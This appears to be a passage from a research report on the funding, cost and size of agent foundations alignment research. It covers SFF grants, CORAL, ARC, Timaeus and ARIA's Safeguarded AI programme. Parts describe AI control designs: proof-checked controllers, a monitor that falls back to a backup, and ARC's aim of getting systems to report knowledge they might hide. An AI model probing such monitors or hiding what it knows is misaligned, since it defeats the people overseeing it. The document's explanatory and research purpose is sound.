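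The method suits agent foundations because few people can judge the work and most of them disagree about it. A theorist needs to convince only one recommender with a budget. The disadvantage is that the recommenders change. In 2024, Eisenstat's programme received $103,000, all from the three recommenders in a specialised track on freedom and none from the six in the main track. In 2025, a largely new group of main-track recommenders, including Bourgon and Soares, supported the programme, and its total rose almost sixfold. The 2025 round was larger, which explains part of the increase, but the change of recommenders probably mattered too.

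A recommender in the 2026 round criticised how SFF runs the process. According to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), recommenders had to consider roughly 200 long applications, often relied on AI summaries, and had little training in drawing the curves. One experienced recommender's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. Decisions took five months, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

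SFF replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and had tools for dividing up the work. Speculators had also approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait. The critic thought SFF did more good than harm and its grants probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget.

These problems could affect theorists more than most applicants. A plan to test AI models is easier to judge in a few minutes than a proposal for a new decision theory, and research that takes years to produce a result gains most from a funder who remembers the last application. A badly drawn curve can also cost a group money. If A had hurried and let the value of the theory group reach zero at $50,000 instead of $100,000, the group would have received about $43,500 and lost more than $33,000.

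### What SFF paid theorists

The table shows awards from Tallinn's 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds to people and groups in agent foundations, broadly defined. It includes Lightspeed Grants for 2023, and gives the Speculation Grant where that was larger than the final award. It excludes programmes that mainly train new researchers.

| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $713,000 | – | – |
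| ALTER | $340,000 | – | $82,000 |
| James Payor | $266,000 | – | $210,000 |
| Jha (agent foundations) | $100,000 | – | – |
| Sam Eisenstat's programme | – | $103,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | – | – | $258,000 |
| AFFINE | – | – | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | – | – | $230,000 |
| CORAL | – | – | $140,000 |
| Timaeus | $455,000 | $343,000 | $276,000 |
| Topos Institute | $70,000 | $213,000 | $220,000 |
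| Simplex | – | $74,000 | – |
| Total | $1.94 million | $0.73 million | $2.25 million |
| Share of the round | 9 percent | 4 percent | 6 percent |

Orthogonal worked on how to give an AI system a mathematically exact goal. Wentworth and Lorell study how different minds come to share the same concepts. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, and Simplex uses computational mechanics. The totals are probably somewhat higher than actual spending on theory, because ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, and Topos, a mathematical institute, also do other things, and Timaeus runs experiments.

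Theorists received more money from Tallinn in 2025 than in 2023, but a smaller share of what he gave. The 2024 figures are low mainly because the round included few individual theorists, and they would be even lower without Timaeus and Topos. Only three recipients in the table (Payor, ALTER and Topos) were funded in both 2023 and 2025 for work mostly or partly outside neural network experiments, so few theorists could have planned several years of research around this income.

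Some of the 2025 money also came with conditions. Of the $276,000 for Timaeus, $206,000 was a matching pledge that paid 75 cents for every dollar Timaeus raised from other donors. Timaeus would have to raise about $275,000 to collect the full match. The money for Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor, CORAL and AFFINE had no such condition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists suggestions for other donors of projects that could use more money than Tallinn was giving.

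The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) cannot recommend money for an independent researcher who has no fiscal sponsor. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell received their grants through Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity that runs the online forum LessWrong, while CORAL used Ashgro. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, including new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The $2 million to $4 million enhancement round could pay for research towards making humans smarter. MIRI's leaders would like such humans to solve alignment.

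### The arguments about funding theory

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff found it hard to tell good agent foundations work from bad. That difficulty is an argument against funding the field, but it also made the staff less confident in their low opinion of the research, which was a reason to give something. The 2017 review of logical induction is good evidence that outsiders can judge at least some of this work. It was weaker evidence that the work would make AI safer. One excellent reviewer was enthusiastic, but a group of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained doubtful on balance.

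The research is also slow. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff gave MIRI some benefit of the doubt on this point, because it had done full-time research for only three years and most of its researchers were recent hires. This defence has weakened over time. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the team's work better than any outside donor, and by 2024 they no longer expected it to produce significant results soon enough.

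A related complaint is that few other people use the results. Open Philanthropy was concerned that MIRI had little contact with universities and very little practical experience of machine learning. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety. One MIRI employee argued in late 2025 that many of the team's ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. That is a form of influence, though a weaker one than engineers using a theorem to build a safer system.

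Open Philanthropy's staff thought a donor's money could make more difference in this field because ordinary funders were unlikely to support the work. They also wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches to safety might fail, and thought MIRI unusually well suited to this. Neglect alone does not justify a grant, since other funders may have examined a subject and found it unpromising, but in 2016 hardly anyone had examined this one. The argument from neglect is somewhat weaker now that Coefficient Giving pays for a whole team at Resolution. Another donor's gift to that team may only save Coefficient Giving money if it would cover the team's costs anyway.

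Agent foundations research costs little compared with most AI research. The expansion that Open Philanthropy turned down in 2016 would have cost roughly $250,000 to $375,000 a year for each extra researcher, and CORAL's two researchers spent about $400,000 between them. The greater loss could be the researchers' time, if they would otherwise do something more useful. Open Philanthropy guessed that MIRI was generally not drawing people away from places where they would do more good, such as leading AI companies. That guess is less likely to be right today, because many more organisations hire people to work on AI safety.

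The last argument is that theory could provide something experiments cannot, which is a proof that an alignment method works given clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy hopes to produce one. If today's methods fail on systems much more capable than people, such a proof might be the only good reason to trust such a system. Christiano may have been relatively optimistic in 2016 for a similar reason, since Open Philanthropy suggested that he had a better sense of how MIRI's work might help with alignment.

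The value of this work depends on how much time is left before transformative AI. The advisers' most confident criticism in 2016 concerned a scenario in which deep learning led to transformative AI by 2036, and AI has since moved quickly in that direction. Even Gillen does not expect the work to help much if superintelligence comes soon. A donor who agrees can still fund it in case AI develops more slowly, or in the hope that AI systems will help theorists finish sooner.

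## Which groups do the work now, and what does it cost?

Outside the new team at Resolution, most agent foundations researchers work alone or in groups of up to eight. The field has the equivalent of about 10 to 15 full-time researchers in the narrow sense, and about 35 to 50 in the broad sense. Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL spends about $200,000 a year per researcher. At that rate, the whole narrow field would cost $2 million to $3 million a year, less than half of what MIRI alone spent in 2020.

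### CORAL

CORAL's two researchers, Kosoy and Alex Appel, want a theory of learning agents that is precise enough to support proofs about alignment. Kosoy describes three main projects.

One line of research studies how a learner can exploit the way complicated things are built from simpler parts. Someone who already understands wheels and engines needs few examples to understand cars. Kosoy expects this kind of structure to exponentially reduce the data and computation a learner needs. The theory might explain why neural networks do well on examples they have never seen, or lead to rival algorithms with stronger guarantees.

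Another project studies agents that reason about their own thinking. It covers logical uncertainty, one of MIRI's original problems, and "traps", which are mistakes an agent cannot undo. Traps are hard to handle in ordinary learning theory, which usually lets the learner try everything and recover from its errors.

CORAL also studies agents that learn about each other. Classical learning theory guarantees success only if the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. When two agents model each other, each would need a hypothesis that contains a mind as complex as its own, so the guarantee usually doesn't apply. Kosoy and Appel hope to avoid this problem with infra-Bayesianism. Even a narrow count of agent foundations groups should include CORAL, because it works on several of MIRI's own research problems.

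Kosoy released a series of video lectures in October 2024. In April 2025 Appel and Kosoy published a paper on regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner can do than the best available strategy. Kosoy published another in June on "ambiguous online learning", in which a learner may give several answers at once. A few other people have started to write about the theory, including Brittany Gelb and Marcus Ogren, according to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research.

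Kosoy does the same research in two other roles, as director of AI research at ALTER and as a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, a university in Haifa.

### CORAL's appeal for a third researcher

CORAL's $400,000 came from five funders, but two of them, MIRI and LTFF, paid Kosoy personally rather than CORAL as a group.

Kosoy's Manifund appeal is undated, but it probably comes from 2025 or early 2026. SFF's published rounds first show an award to CORAL itself in 2025. The appeal also doesn't mention two funders that the 2025 survey lists for the learning-theoretic agenda, Coefficient Giving and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). If this dating is right, MIRI was still paying for some of Kosoy's theory around the time its own agent foundations team left, or afterwards.

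Kosoy wanted to find someone to train and write papers with. The appeal listed three risks: CORAL might not find a suitable person, the person it found might not be skilled enough, or the chosen line of research might not work. Nobody donated or commented, but this is weak evidence of what donors think of the theory, since there is no sign that many of them considered it.

Kosoy had already tried to expand the programme in 2022, when a regrant from the FTX Future Fund allowed ALTER to advertise for a researcher to join it. The job was remote and open to applicants in most of the world, but Kosoy required a record of mathematical research that included proving original, non-trivial theorems. A separate charitable project with the same initials, the ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project, collects donations for researchers who follow the agenda.

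CORAL's prospects seem to have improved despite the failed appeal. AISI and Coefficient Giving both have far more money than the donors who browse Manifund, although the survey does not give the size of their support. It is less clear whether CORAL has found its third researcher. The survey estimates that three people work on the agenda and names Gergely Szücs alongside Kosoy and Appel. However, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also estimated three while naming only two. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September 2025, lists two people at CORAL.

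### Wentworth and Lorell

John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when two minds that learn about the same world will form concepts that can be translated into each other. If an AI system's concept of a person or a lie corresponds to a human one, people could look for it inside the system and perhaps define the system's goals in terms of it.

Wentworth and Lorell's main tool is the "natural latent", a summary of what several parts of a system have in common. For example, the temperature of a room explains why different thermometers in it agree, and anyone with many readings can work it out almost as well after losing one of the thermometers. In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell proved that a summary with both of these properties can be translated into the terms of another observer who makes the same predictions. A year earlier, they had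 reported that mixing in a tiny amount of a different distribution could destroy a natural latent.

This work is agent foundations only in the broad sense, but the pair have also written a proposal for the shutdown problem, which is clearly one of MIRI's research problems. SFF and EA Funds, which runs LTFF, have both supported research on natural abstractions.

### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its theorists want to predict what a neural network will do by reasoning about its internal structure rather than by running it many times.

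The difference matters most for rare disasters. If a network does something terrible on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs has about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure. ARC hopes to find a method that estimates such probabilities from the network itself and is provably at least as accurate as sampling.

This goal is narrower than the one ARC began with. In 2023 ARC was looking for ways to make an AI system report what it knows even when the system has a reason to hide it, and ARC published nothing on the subject that year. It has since published work on estimating the probability of rare outputs and a "computational no-coincidence" conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture holds that if a circuit has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit, there is a short explanation that a computer can use to recognise this. John Dunbar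 and Scott Aaronson, a well-known academic computer scientist, have since studied the conjecture for wide neural networks.

Dávid Matolcsi, whom the 2024 survey listed as an ARC researcher, published a critique called *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* in 2025 and has also criticised Kosoy's agenda. Donors in this field struggle to find reviewers, so a critic who has worked through the mathematics is valuable.

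The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists $1.7 million in publicly announced funding for ARC for 2023 and 2024, from SFF and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. ARC's work only marginally fits the broad sense of agent foundations, because most of its results are about neural networks in general and would apply equally to a network without goals.

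### Timaeus and Simplex

Timaeus started in 2023 and is the largest of these groups, with about eight people. It studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, and whether researchers could notice a dangerous change as it happens. It uses singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, to measure how complex a solution the network has found. A sudden shift in that measure can mark when the network's internal structure reorganises.

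Much of Timaeus's recent work applies the theory to language models. One 2025 paper, *Embryology of a Language Model*, follows how a model's internal structure develops, and others trace a model's behaviour to the training examples that shaped it. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Manifund, SFF and EA Funds as funders of this area and cites critiques by Dmitry Vaintrob and Joar Skalse.

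Simplex, which Paul Riechers and Adam Shai have run since 2024, studies networks that have already learned to predict. It asks what such a network must keep track of and whether researchers can find that information in its internal activity. It uses computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield developed. When a source of symbols switches between hidden states, a good predictor has to maintain a set of probabilities over those states and update it with every symbol. These sets of probabilities form a geometric shape. Researchers can calculate the shape in advance, train a network on the source, and check whether the same shape appears inside the network.

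In 2025 Riechers, Shai and their collaborators used this approach to explain patterns in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. SFF, the Astera Institute (a private science funder) and Coefficient Giving fund this kind of research.

Both groups do agent foundations research only in the broad sense of the term. Both can run experiments, which probably helped Timaeus grow to four times the size of CORAL.

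### Orthogonal

Tamsin Leake's group Orthogonal, founded in 2023, tried to define a goal mathematically that would be safe to give to an AI system of unlimited power. Researchers would then have to design a real system that pursued that goal well enough.

Leake's proposal for the goal was called question-answer counterfactual intervals. A researcher is given a question, stored as a particular string of data, and later stores an answer. The AI system works out what answer the researcher would have stored if the question had been different. Many such hypothetical questions could give the imagined researcher far more time to think than any real person has, and the system would take its goal from the resulting answers. This avoids specifying human values directly, but the system must first identify the right piece of data and the right researcher in a mathematical description of the universe.

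Orthogonal had roughly three people in 2023 and one in 2025. The 2024 survey lists one output for that year, the post *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, and the 2025 survey has no entry for the proposal. Orthogonal has therefore either stopped or become very quiet. *Methodology* warns that leaving someone out is not strong evidence against them, so the missing entry alone does not show which.

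### New groups and abandoned projects

The most important new group is Resolution's five-person team. Softmax, a company Emmett Shear co-founded, appeared in 2025 with about three people working on alignment. Shear and his colleagues see alignment as something that happens among many agents, including those that make up a larger whole, as cells make up a body. Their work therefore counts as agent foundations in the broad sense.

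A looser group around Sahil K worries that today's methods for inspecting AI systems may stop working if future systems no longer run as large tables of numbers on graphics chips. The group wants to describe a system's goals in a way that does not depend on what the system is made of. It uses category theory, a very general branch of mathematics, to check that the description carries over from one kind of system to another. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists eight people in this area, along with the Topos Institute, but no funder.

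Several other projects have ended or turned into something else:

- Thomas Kwa, Peter Barnett and Vivek Hebbar set out to study the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities could suddenly extend much further than its good behaviour. They moved on to idealised goal-directed thinking and had published a post-mortem by the end of 2023. Hebbar had received $269,200 through Lightspeed Grants.
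- Shard theory, which describes an agent as a collection of competing influences rather than a single goal, became mostly experimental work on neural networks by 2024.
- Chris Lakin worked full-time in 2023 on a mathematical account of the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The estimate for the topic fell to half a person in 2024, and it has no entry of its own in 2025.

Few of these projects lasted more than two or three years. CORAL is unusual because it has kept the same agenda and the same two people throughout.

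### What does a researcher cost?

CORAL spent about $200,000 for each of its two researchers. If a third person did a full share of the work, the figure would be about $133,000 per person. Kosoy did not break down the total, but planned to spend the money for the new post on salary, employment costs, administration and conference travel. The $200,000 presumably covers the same things, so the researchers receive a good deal less. It may also leave out some costs, such as any stipend the Technion pays Kosoy.

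The best public figures for the other groups are grant amounts. A grant can cover more or less than a year, and a group may have other income.

| Group | People in 2025 | Public figure | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 2 or 3 | about $400,000 spent in a year | Narrow |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 2 | $488,000 awarded in 2025 | Mostly broad |
| ARC (theory) | 4 | $1.7 million announced for 2023 and 2024 | Broad, loosely |
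| Timaeus | 8 | $276,000 awarded in 2025, mostly matching funds | Broad |
| Simplex | 2 | $74,000 awarded in 2024 | Broad |
| Orthogonal | 1 | $713,000 awarded in 2023 | Narrow |
| Softmax | 3 | none | Broad |

Wentworth and Lorell's awards come to $244,000 each. If ARC's $1.7 million paid for two years of work by four to six people, it spent $140,000 to $215,000 a year on each person. These figures are close to CORAL's, so $200,000 a year is a reasonable guess for the cost of an independent theorist. Timaeus must have substantial income from elsewhere, because its SFF award is less than $35,000 a person.

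MIRI was more expensive. Its total spending in 2020 was about $386,000 per member of its research staff, but that included managers, offices and everything else MIRI did. A small group avoids most of these costs by having its researchers do fundraising and administration themselves, which takes time away from research.

Announced funding can also be badly incomplete. The 2024 survey lists $55,000 for Orthogonal in 2023 and 2024, less than a tenth of what Tallinn's two grant programmes awarded it in 2023 alone. Its $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda is less than a third of what CORAL later reported spending in one year. A total based on the survey's figures would therefore greatly understate the cost of theory.

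At $200,000 a person, the broad field would cost $7 million to $10 million a year. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with its main donor's money. One percent of that would pay for everyone in the field. The true cost is probably rising, because Resolution has promised salaries well above what nonprofits usually pay.

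### How many people work on it?

The *Shallow review* gives no head count for its entry on agent foundations, but it does give estimates for seven related entries: tiling agents, two kinds of corrigibility research, natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda, ARC's work and Sahil K's. For six of these the estimate is "1-10", and the seven together total between 9 and 63 people. Adding the entries that include Timaeus and Simplex, at 10 to 50 each, brings the total to between 29 and 163.

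The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 different people under agent foundations, tiling agents, corrigibility and the learning-theoretic agenda, excluding the researchers at Dovetail, who work on agent foundations in the broad sense. Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, James Payor, and the one person at Orthogonal bring the total to 17. Some of them spend only part of their time on these problems, so there are probably 10 to 15 full-time equivalents in the narrow sense.

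Under the broad definition of agent foundations, the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts five people at Dovetail, four at ARC, eight at Timaeus, two at Simplex and three at Softmax. Eight people in Sahil K's area and two working on natural abstractions bring the total to 49, or perhaps 35 to 50 full-time equivalents. This excludes most theorists at universities and AI companies.

The survey's list of publications supports a similar figure. Its entries for agent foundations and the seven related areas contain 61 of roughly 800 links, or just under 8 percent. This is weak evidence because some of the 61 links are to work by people who would not say they work on agent foundations, such as cryptographers who study hidden backdoors in neural networks.

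Technical AI safety research as a whole had 620 full-time equivalents in September 2025, according to the growth analysis. The narrow field makes up about 2 percent of that total and the broad field 6 to 8 percent. Another 500 or so people work on AI governance, advocacy and similar subjects.

All of these numbers have weaknesses. The surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say in *Methodology* that they mostly capture work on problems that are clear enough to write a paper about, which is a serious limitation in a field where researchers often spend years finding the right question. Some people, including Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Wentworth and Lorell, appear under several headings. Someone from AE Studio complained beneath the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the company's entry linked to real work under invented titles,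 apparently written by a language model. The surveyors used language models to sort links but said that they wrote the review themselves.

The growth analysis has different problems. It uses a list of organisations found with an AI research tool, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. Apart Research, which runs research contests, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. One commenter objected that the method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics, including those in China. It probably also undercounts the AI companies, since it gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 85 people between them. The 2025 survey estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on adjusting models' behaviour after their initial training, though it counts this as safety research only "in some sense". Including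 them would roughly halve agent foundations' share.

Counting researchers by employer is especially misleading for theorists. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 18 people in agent foundations, including ten at MIRI, and eight after MIRI drops out in 2024. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant continued their research after leaving MIRI. The analysis stopped counting them because they no longer had an employer, although it lists Steven Byrnes, who also works alone, as an organisation of one.

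The field has become a smaller part of AI safety. The growth analysis estimates that the number of technical safety researchers doubled from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. Nothing in these groups' records suggests that the number of people working on MIRI's problems also doubled.

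## What did Britain's research agency ARIA pay theorists to do?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, paid theorists to design a mathematical language for describing part of the world, defining what counts as safe there, and proving that an AI system meets that definition. The work is part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA planned to spend about £5.4 million on the theory over two years and chose 22 projects. Only Vanessa Kosoy's project was agent foundations in the narrow sense, and it had closed by November 2025.

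### How a proof could make an AI system safe

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and directed it for almost three years. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) began with the same complaint about testing that Soares and Fallenstein had made ten years earlier. An unsafe answer shows testers that there is a problem, but a long run of good answers is weak evidence about questions nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in a precisely defined set, even if the set is infinite.

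Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) names the parts such a guarantee needs: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In ARIA's plan they fit together like this:

1. Experts, helped by AI systems, write the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. People review every change to it.
2. The people affected agree on a safety specification. In Dalrymple's sample, the AI must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
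3. Engineers train an AI system to act as the controller.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
5. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and people deploy the controller only if the proof is correct.

People have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI system that found the proof, because a false proof would fail the check.

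Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres, and at least 20 must stay in it for firefighters. Each minute the town uses between 2 and 6 cubic metres, and the pump can add between 0 and 10. If the level is now *x*, and over the next minute the pump adds *u* and the town uses *d*, the new level is *x* + *u* − *d*. This equation and the limits on *u* and *d* are the world model. The specification is that the level always stays between 20 and 100.

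If the tank starts within these limits, it is enough to prove that one more minute can never take it outside them. The worst cases are the highest and lowest demand, so the controller must satisfy

*x* + *u* − 6 ≥ 20 and *x* + *u* − 2 ≤ 100.

Any pump setting satisfies both conditions when the level is between 26 and 92. The proof therefore only has to show that the controller adds at least 26 − *x* when the level is below 26, and at most 102 − *x* when it is above 92. The controller can be a neural network that nobody otherwise understands.

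Real demand has no firm upper limit, since a pipe can burst. If the chance that demand leaves the expected range is at most one in ten billion each minute, the chance that it does so at least once in a year is at most about one in 19,000, which would meet a limit of one in 10,000.

Dalrymple also considered pairing the controller with a simple backup. A monitor checks each action before the controller takes it, and switches to the backup unless the monitor can show that the backup could still recover afterwards. For the tank, the backup could run the pump at full power below 60 cubic metres and turn it off above that. Engineers would then need to prove only that the monitor and the backup work.

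The proof covers only the model of the tank, so the tank can still run dry if the gauge sticks or the model leaves out a leak, even when every step of the proof is correct. Dalrymple expected critics to object that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that verified systems would perform too badly to compete, and that nobody would use them. He divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications to answer these objections in turn. The first objection is weak for a water tank but much stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody has a mathematical model of everything the assistant might affect. ARIA's most ambitious hope was to join up models of every process critical to humanity's safety.

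### The call for theorists

ARIA started with theory because most of the programme depended on it. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), opened in April 2024 for a strand named TA1.1.

The theorists' main problem was that different fields describe the world in different mathematical languages. An engineer may model a power line with differential equations, while a logistics company models deliveries as a network of discrete events. Systems from different fields also affect one another. For instance, a lockdown during an epidemic changes electricity demand, so a planner may need to connect a model of the disease to a model of the grid.

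ARIA wanted a common framework in which people could write and connect all these models. The framework had to handle known probabilities as well as cases like the tank's demand, where people know a range but not how likely each value is. It also had to let people change one part of a model without redoing the whole proof. ARIA intended the result to be a single dissertation-length definition of the languages, with one theorist as lead author. It compared the best outcome to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most databases.

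The terms suited theorists unusually well. Applicants had to choose one problem that might be critical to the framework, state exactly what would count as a solution, and compare two or three approaches, but they did not need a plan for the whole framework. Individuals could apply, and ARIA was willing to buy more than 80 percent of a senior academic's time. Theorists could change problems partway through if they discussed it with the director.

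To judge work that few outsiders understand, ARIA would give everyone in the programme a confidential survey twice a year about the others' work and how well they collaborated. It would also ask whether other theorists were using a project's results. This costs much less than commissioning outside reviews, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that Open Philanthropy had with MIRI, since theorists can be enthusiastic about work that never makes an AI system safer.

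Unlike MIRI, ARIA required its theorists to publish openly. Dalrymple planned to keep secret only the machine learning part of the programme, which he thought could help people misuse AI.

ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, for which existing recipients had to apply again. Together these sums are about 9 percent of the programme's budget. The awards were far from equal. The University of Oxford reported £682,000 for its project on categorical probability, while an equal split of the first year's money among the 22 projects would have given each about £159,000. Either most other projects received much less than Oxford's, or ARIA spent more on theory than it had planned.

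### The 22 projects

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists every project with its leader. The table groups the projects by subject, starting with those closest to agent foundations. The grouping is based mostly on project titles, and several projects would fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Projects | Active in late 2026 | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and prediction by agents | 2 | 1 | Kosoy, Rosas |
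| General theory of systems | 3 | 3 | Corfield, Myers, Capucci |
| Languages for probabilistic and other models | 9 | 6 | Kammar, Zanasi, Bonchi, Master and Mihejevs, Staton, Hadzihasanovic, Kavvos, Sobocinski, Gambino |
| Verification of programs and AI systems | 8 | 5 | Abate, Calinescu, Komendantskaya and Atkey, Yoshida, Silva, Giacobbe, Gogioso, Rajani and Orchard |

University researchers lead sixteen of the projects. The other six went to two independent researchers (David Corfield and Matteo Capucci), a small company and three research organisations, including Kosoy's employer, ALTER. ARIA mainly funds work in Britain, but it also paid theorists in Pisa and Tallinn.

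Most of these people were already working on category theory, probability or program verification, and would not say they study agency. ARIA therefore added few people to agent foundations, even in the broad sense. But it showed that a public agency would pay pure mathematicians to work on AI safety without their first having to persuade a donor who shared their view of the risks.

### Kosoy's and Rosas's projects

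Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", connects most clearly with ARIA's programme in its treatment of uncertainty. The tank's operators know that demand lies between 2 and 6 but have no probabilities for the values in that range. One way to represent this is the set of all probability distributions that fit what they know. ARIA's call described such sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which also uses sets of distributions, is a theory of how an agent should learn and act when it cannot narrow the set to one. Roughly, the agent chooses the policy whose worst-case result across the set is best.

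This addresses the main weakness of the gatekeeper plan, which is that a proof for one exact world model may be worthless if the model is slightly wrong. If a proof holds for a large set of models, only one of them has to be right.

Kosoy's video lectures and the papers on regret bounds and ambiguous online learning appeared during the first phase of the theory strand, although CORAL had other funders. ARIA wanted a language in which engineers could write models and proofs. The papers are about how well a learner can perform, and their results overlap with that goal but do not lead directly to such a language.

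Fernando Rosas of the University of Sussex leads "A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models via Multi-Scale Compositional Abstractions". In computational mechanics, a model keeps only the information that helps predict a process. The operators of a water tank, for example, need to know the water level but not where each drop is, so the model can treat two tanks with the same level as being in the same state.

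"Multi-scale" refers to models of the same system at different levels of detail, and "compositional" to models built by joining smaller ones. ARIA's call asked for sound ways to replace a detailed model with a simpler one, so that a guarantee proved for the simple model also holds for the detailed one. Without such simplification, proofs about anything as large as a power grid would probably be too big to find. Like Simplex's work, the project is agent foundations in the broad sense.

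### What the category theory and the verification were for

ARIA's main hope for a common language was category theory, which describes how things connect and combine while ignoring what they are made of. Many of the projects use string diagrams, which are drawings of boxes joined by wires. Every drawing has an exact mathematical meaning, and a box could stand for a pump, a program or a neural network. If the theory works, people can join two diagrams and work out what the combined system does from what they know about each part.

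Proofs could then combine in the same way. Capucci and David Jaz Myers published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is like a measure of energy that keeps falling, so finding one proves that a system settles down. In their approach, engineers prove that each part behaves well if its neighbours do, then combine these proofs into one for the whole system.

The verification projects worked on the proofs themselves. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham is about supermartingale certificates. Such a certificate is a danger score that is never negative, equals at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.0001, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.0001. Finding such a score can be very hard, so an AI system can do the search. Checking a proposed score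 is generally much easier.

Two other verification projects, both at Oxford, dealt with different parts of the same task. Alessandro Abate's team is working on certificates for AI agents, and Nobuko Yoshida's project was about uncertainty in how autonomous components communicate.

### The change of course in November 2025

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, such as AI systems good at writing world models and finding proofs. It funded a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

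In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and its chief executive agreed.

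Later events support that judgement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude, the company's general AI model, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. A specialised team starting in early 2026 might well have spent much of its money developing abilities that companies were about to sell.

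ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools part of the programme, which includes the theory strand. The tools were originally for computer-controlled physical systems, such as power grids, but ARIA now also wanted them to verify software and computer chips, and to help people oversee research done by AI systems.

The cancellation did not end Kosoy's project. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* already listed the same seven projects as closed on 6 November, three weeks before the announcement. The first phase had been due to end in September, so these were probably the projects that did not continue into the second. Their leaders may not have applied, or ARIA may have turned them down. Three of the six projects outside universities closed, compared with four of the 16 at universities, but the numbers are too small to suggest a bias.

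### The turn to cybersecurity

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann had worked on the programme from the start, and had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists to study intelligent behaviour. The handover was normal for ARIA, whose directors usually serve three years. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the fixed terms force directors to cut projects that are not working and put more into promising ones.

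Ammann's new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026. Dalrymple had hoped countries would agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann judged timely agreement had become less likely and proposed making society more resilient instead, beginning with cybersecurity. AI systems were making attacks easier, and engineers had already shown that proofs could protect real software, including a helicopter's.

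The theory strand kept its original goal of a common modelling language, with category theory as the main approach. Ammann's reading list includes work by Capucci, Myers, Giacobbe and Abate, but nothing by Kosoy or Rosas.

ARIA has since put much more money into applications. After a call that closed in July 2026, it chose eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million in total, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The £22 million is about four times what ARIA had planned to spend on theory. The projects' aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

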